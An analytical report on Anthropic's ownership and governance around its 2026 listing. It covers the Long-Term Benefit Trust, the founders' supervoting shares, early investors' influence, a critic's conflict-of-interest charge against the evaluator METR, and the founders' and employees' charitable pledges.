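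Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters listed in an unpublished investors' agreement needed either the approval of the preferred holders' director or the support of 61% of the board. The Trust was due to fill three of what were then five board seats, or 60%, so its directors could not have approved these matters alone. According to loops, the charter of September 2026 no longer contained this rule, although the unpublished agreement probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

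Moskovitz had better access than most investors. He served as a board observer, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. An observer usually attends meetings and reads the directors' papers but cannot vote. In 2023 the board also included Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* page. Whoever elected Muehlhauser, these two positions gave the largest donor to AI safety work a close view of how Anthropic made decisions. Bankman-Fried did not get such access, although he had invested far more than Moskovitz.

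### The Trust and the founders' share

The two main limits on outside shareholders came after the early rounds. The Trust was meant to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The founders received their special share in November 2026, just before the listing.

The Trust owns one Class T share, which has no claim on profits but elects four of the seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and choose their own successors, so no investor appoints them. Under a rule quoted in the online discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust's full rights would begin in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition brought the start date forward to November 2024.

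The Trust's majority on the board depends on one seat. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, which left three Trust directors and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so during the vacancy he could have decided votes that split the Trust's directors from the rest.

The founders' share, Class F, has no claim on profits either. Anthropic issued it to a company owned by its seven co-founders, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, and this general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Someone who bought every Class A share would still be outvoted if the founders voted together.

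The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had not previously had extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had to ask its shareholders to approve giving the founders this power. Any early investors who still held voting shares were therefore deciding whether to accept a permanent minority of the votes.

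The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their shares at about $99 billion at the last private price, roughly a tenth of the company. The table gives approximate figures for after the listing. The figures assume that the Series A shares became Class A shares, and that most stock not held by Amazon or Google has voting rights.

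| Holder | Part of the stock | General vote | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 9% | At least 50.1% | Three |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None | None |
| Series A shares | Under 3% | About 2% | None |
| Former FTX stake | About 2.5% | None until resold, then about 2% | None |

The former FTX shares can gain votes on resale, but 2% of a vote that the founders control makes little difference.

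Preferred stock normally turns into ordinary stock when a company lists, so Series A shareholders' separate say over the Trust has probably ended too. Mowshowitz reads the listing document as letting the founders overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees support them. Employees other than the founders get their own class of shares, which lets them vote on a few limited matters. He also concludes that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Outside investors don't control either outcome.

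### Agreement is not influence

Investors without formal power can still influence a company, because its leaders may listen to them or want them to invest again. Such influence is hard to detect when investors and founders agreed from the start.

Suppose some vegetarians lend a friend money to open a vegetarian restaurant. The lenders are delighted that the menu has no meat, but they did not cause this, because their friend was already a vegetarian. They would have influenced the menu if the friend had planned to serve fish and dropped it after they complained.

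Anthropic's founders were drawn to the ideas of effective altruism well before they met Bankman-Fried. Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer, recalls a car journey with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, that they spent discussing how to find the charitable causes that could do the most good, according to KQED. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the first staff came from the AI safety community and many came from effective altruism. The founders would probably have hired the same sort of people if a venture firm had funded them instead.

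No public minutes, messages or testimony show that Anthropic changed a release, an appointment or a policy because an early investor asked. Such a record would be good evidence of influence, especially if the change cost the company money.

Moskovitz and Nishad Singh reportedly believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier. This may mean that investors' wishes shaped its early plans, or only that Amodei told them what they wanted to hear. Either way, they could not enforce that understanding when Anthropic released a leading model in March 2024.

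According to Jacobine, Moskovitz now says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Tallinn has called for a pause in AI training. Both men have made their case to journalists, which is some evidence that neither can settle the matter privately with Amodei.

The early investors may have affected Anthropic most by asking for little and being patient, which gave the founders more freedom without giving the investors more control.

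Anthropic has since grown well beyond the circle it came from. It had about 40 staff in April 2022 and now has more than 5,000, so even if all 40 had been effective altruists and had stayed, they would make up less than 1% of the workforce. That share understates their importance, because the founders still run the company and early employees often end up in senior jobs. Even so, former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

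Some of Anthropic's old allies have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to make AI developers compete on safety and remained true to its vision. Adler and the protesters did not fund the company, so their opposition is not direct evidence about its investors, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI safety movement runs Anthropic.

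### Moskovitz's shares and the groups they may fund

The company can also influence its investors and the causes they support. Moskovitz's early investment may now be one of the largest sources of money for AI safety work, though Bankman-Fried's customers lost any chance of the later profit on Anthropic.

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, which would reinvest the returns. Their spokesman told the *New York Times* that they did this in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares. He would not name the non-profit.

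Kevin Bass, a critic who posts as kevinnbass (2026), wrote in September that the shares belong to the Good Ventures Foundation and make up most of its portfolio. He put their value at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later.

The growth he describes is plausible. At the May 2026 price of $589.01, $7.7 billion equals about 13.1 million pre-split shares. If those shares were worth $500 million in early 2025, the price then was about $38, somewhat more than the $30 the FTX estate received the previous spring. If Moskovitz had bought them all in the Series A, he would have paid about $34 million. They were worth $12.7 billion at the first-day close.

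This calculation supports the size of the increase but not the claim about who owns the shares. Private foundations in the United States must list their investments in public tax returns, so a return covering 2025 would show whether Bass identified the right foundation and how much of its wealth is in Anthropic.

#### The charge against METR

Bass mainly criticises METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that Amodei has proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. Bass argues that METR cannot be independent because its funders depend on Anthropic's share price. He says the same donors support the Tarbell Center, which he accuses of placing frightening articles about AI in newspapers and magazines. In his account, Anthropic's growth funds more alarm about AI, which creates demand for regulation that METR is ready to provide. He wants Congress to investigate.

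He goes too far when he says the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if he is right about the shares, the money comes from a donor who owns part of Anthropic, and the company cannot cancel a grant from the donor's foundation. He also gives no figure for what METR receives from Good Ventures, so readers cannot tell whether losing the money would close METR or barely affect it.

It is reasonable to worry that an evaluator funded by an Anthropic shareholder might hide the company's most serious faults. Suppose an evaluator gets half its budget from a foundation with $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, then publishes a report that lowers the share price by 10%. The foundation loses $770 million but still has $6.9 billion, nearly fourteen times what the shares were worth in early 2025, and can easily renew the grant. The evaluator therefore has little financial reason to hide an ordinary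 fault, but more reason to hide one that could ruin Anthropic. Finding such faults is the most important part of its job.

Moskovitz's wishes probably matter more than his stake. He has given up any personal profit from the shares and says publicly that Anthropic is moving too fast, so an evaluator trying to please him would not obviously go easy on the company. Foundation staff might be less detached, since a higher share price would fund more of their other projects.

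The accusation about a publicity machine is much weaker, because many of the people raising the alarm want things that would damage Anthropic. The protesters on listing day demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build still more powerful ones. Mowshowitz identifies recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. kevinnbass presents Coxon as a product of the Anthropic network, but a company would be unlikely to promote itself by calling for a ban on its main plan.

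Neither METR nor Good Ventures appears to have answered Bass publicly. Open Philanthropy answered earlier accusations of this kind by saying that people across the political spectrum share its view of the risks from AI. That answer is relevant to whether the fear of AI is sincere, but it doesn't address the shares.

The foundation could deal with them by selling its shares and buying a wide range of other investments. It may not be able to sell yet, because most holders cannot do so for up to 180 days after the listing, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). In the meantime, evaluators could name their main donors in each report and say which of them own shares in the company under test. This would take very little effort and would let readers judge the conflict.

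### The pledges at the listing

Moskovitz's holding is small compared with what Anthropic, its employees and its founders have promised to charity. The table values the promises at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November. The figures for the company and its staff are based on Canelakes's update of a *TechCrunch* estimate. The founders' figure is adjusted from the Associated Press's estimate of $112 billion, which used the listing price of $83.

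| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but has set no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| 80% of the founders' shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding |

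The Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns, received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total at the end of June 2026. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which *TechCrunch* takes to be the listing price. If so, the next addition would require a share price of about $124.50.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching scheme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. Charities can therefore expect $4 million from an early employee's pledge of $1 million in stock. Much of the money may first go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants over time and have no minimum annual payout.

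The founders' promise is the largest and least certain. The listing document calls it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell all the shares they want to.

#### How much might reach effective altruist causes?

Nobody has promised any of this money to effective altruism. But the three sources total about $262 billion, so even a small fraction would change the movement. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away a little over $5 billion. Two percent of the pledges would match that, and 10% would be five times as much.

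The matching scheme seems the most likely route. It is most generous to people who have been at Anthropic longest, many of whom came from effective altruism or AI safety. Some of the founders have thought for decades about which charities do the most good, so part of their money may go to such charities too.

The company's own early gifts look quite different. Anthropic pledged $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. These are worthy causes, but effective altruists, who look for the cheapest way to save a life, would not normally choose them. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to placing early-career workers at non-profits to help them use AI. None of this shows what the founders and employees will do with their own shares, which are worth far more.

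#### The conflicts it creates

The pledges raise a more direct conflict than the one Bass describes, because the founders run Anthropic and Moskovitz does not. An AI safety charity that hopes for a founder's gift has a reason to be polite about the company, even if no one asks it to be. Because hundreds or thousands of employees are giving too, a critic might put off many possible donors at once. Charities can reduce the danger by refusing such gifts, as some groups that evaluate or lobby AI companies probably should. But if most of the money for AI safety eventually comes from AI shares, refusing may leave them with few other funders.

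The trustees face a similar problem. They are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, but in 2025 they included Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action. If either organisation had received a large gift of Anthropic stock, its head would have had a reason to care about the share price while helping to choose the company's directors, even though the gift would not have made that person rich.

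Even charities with no interest in AI could come to depend on Anthropic's growth. Its shares swung by more than $30 in their first three days of trading, which changed the value of the Public Benefit Fund alone by about $25 billion. The fund gets more shares only after the price has risen a long way, which strengthens the incentive to favor growth.

The pledges may also affect the founders' judgement. A founder who has promised to give away 80% of the money can see a wish for a higher share price as generosity, while someone who planned to keep it all could recognise the same wish as self-interest. The pledge may therefore make it harder for a founder to accept that the company should slow down.
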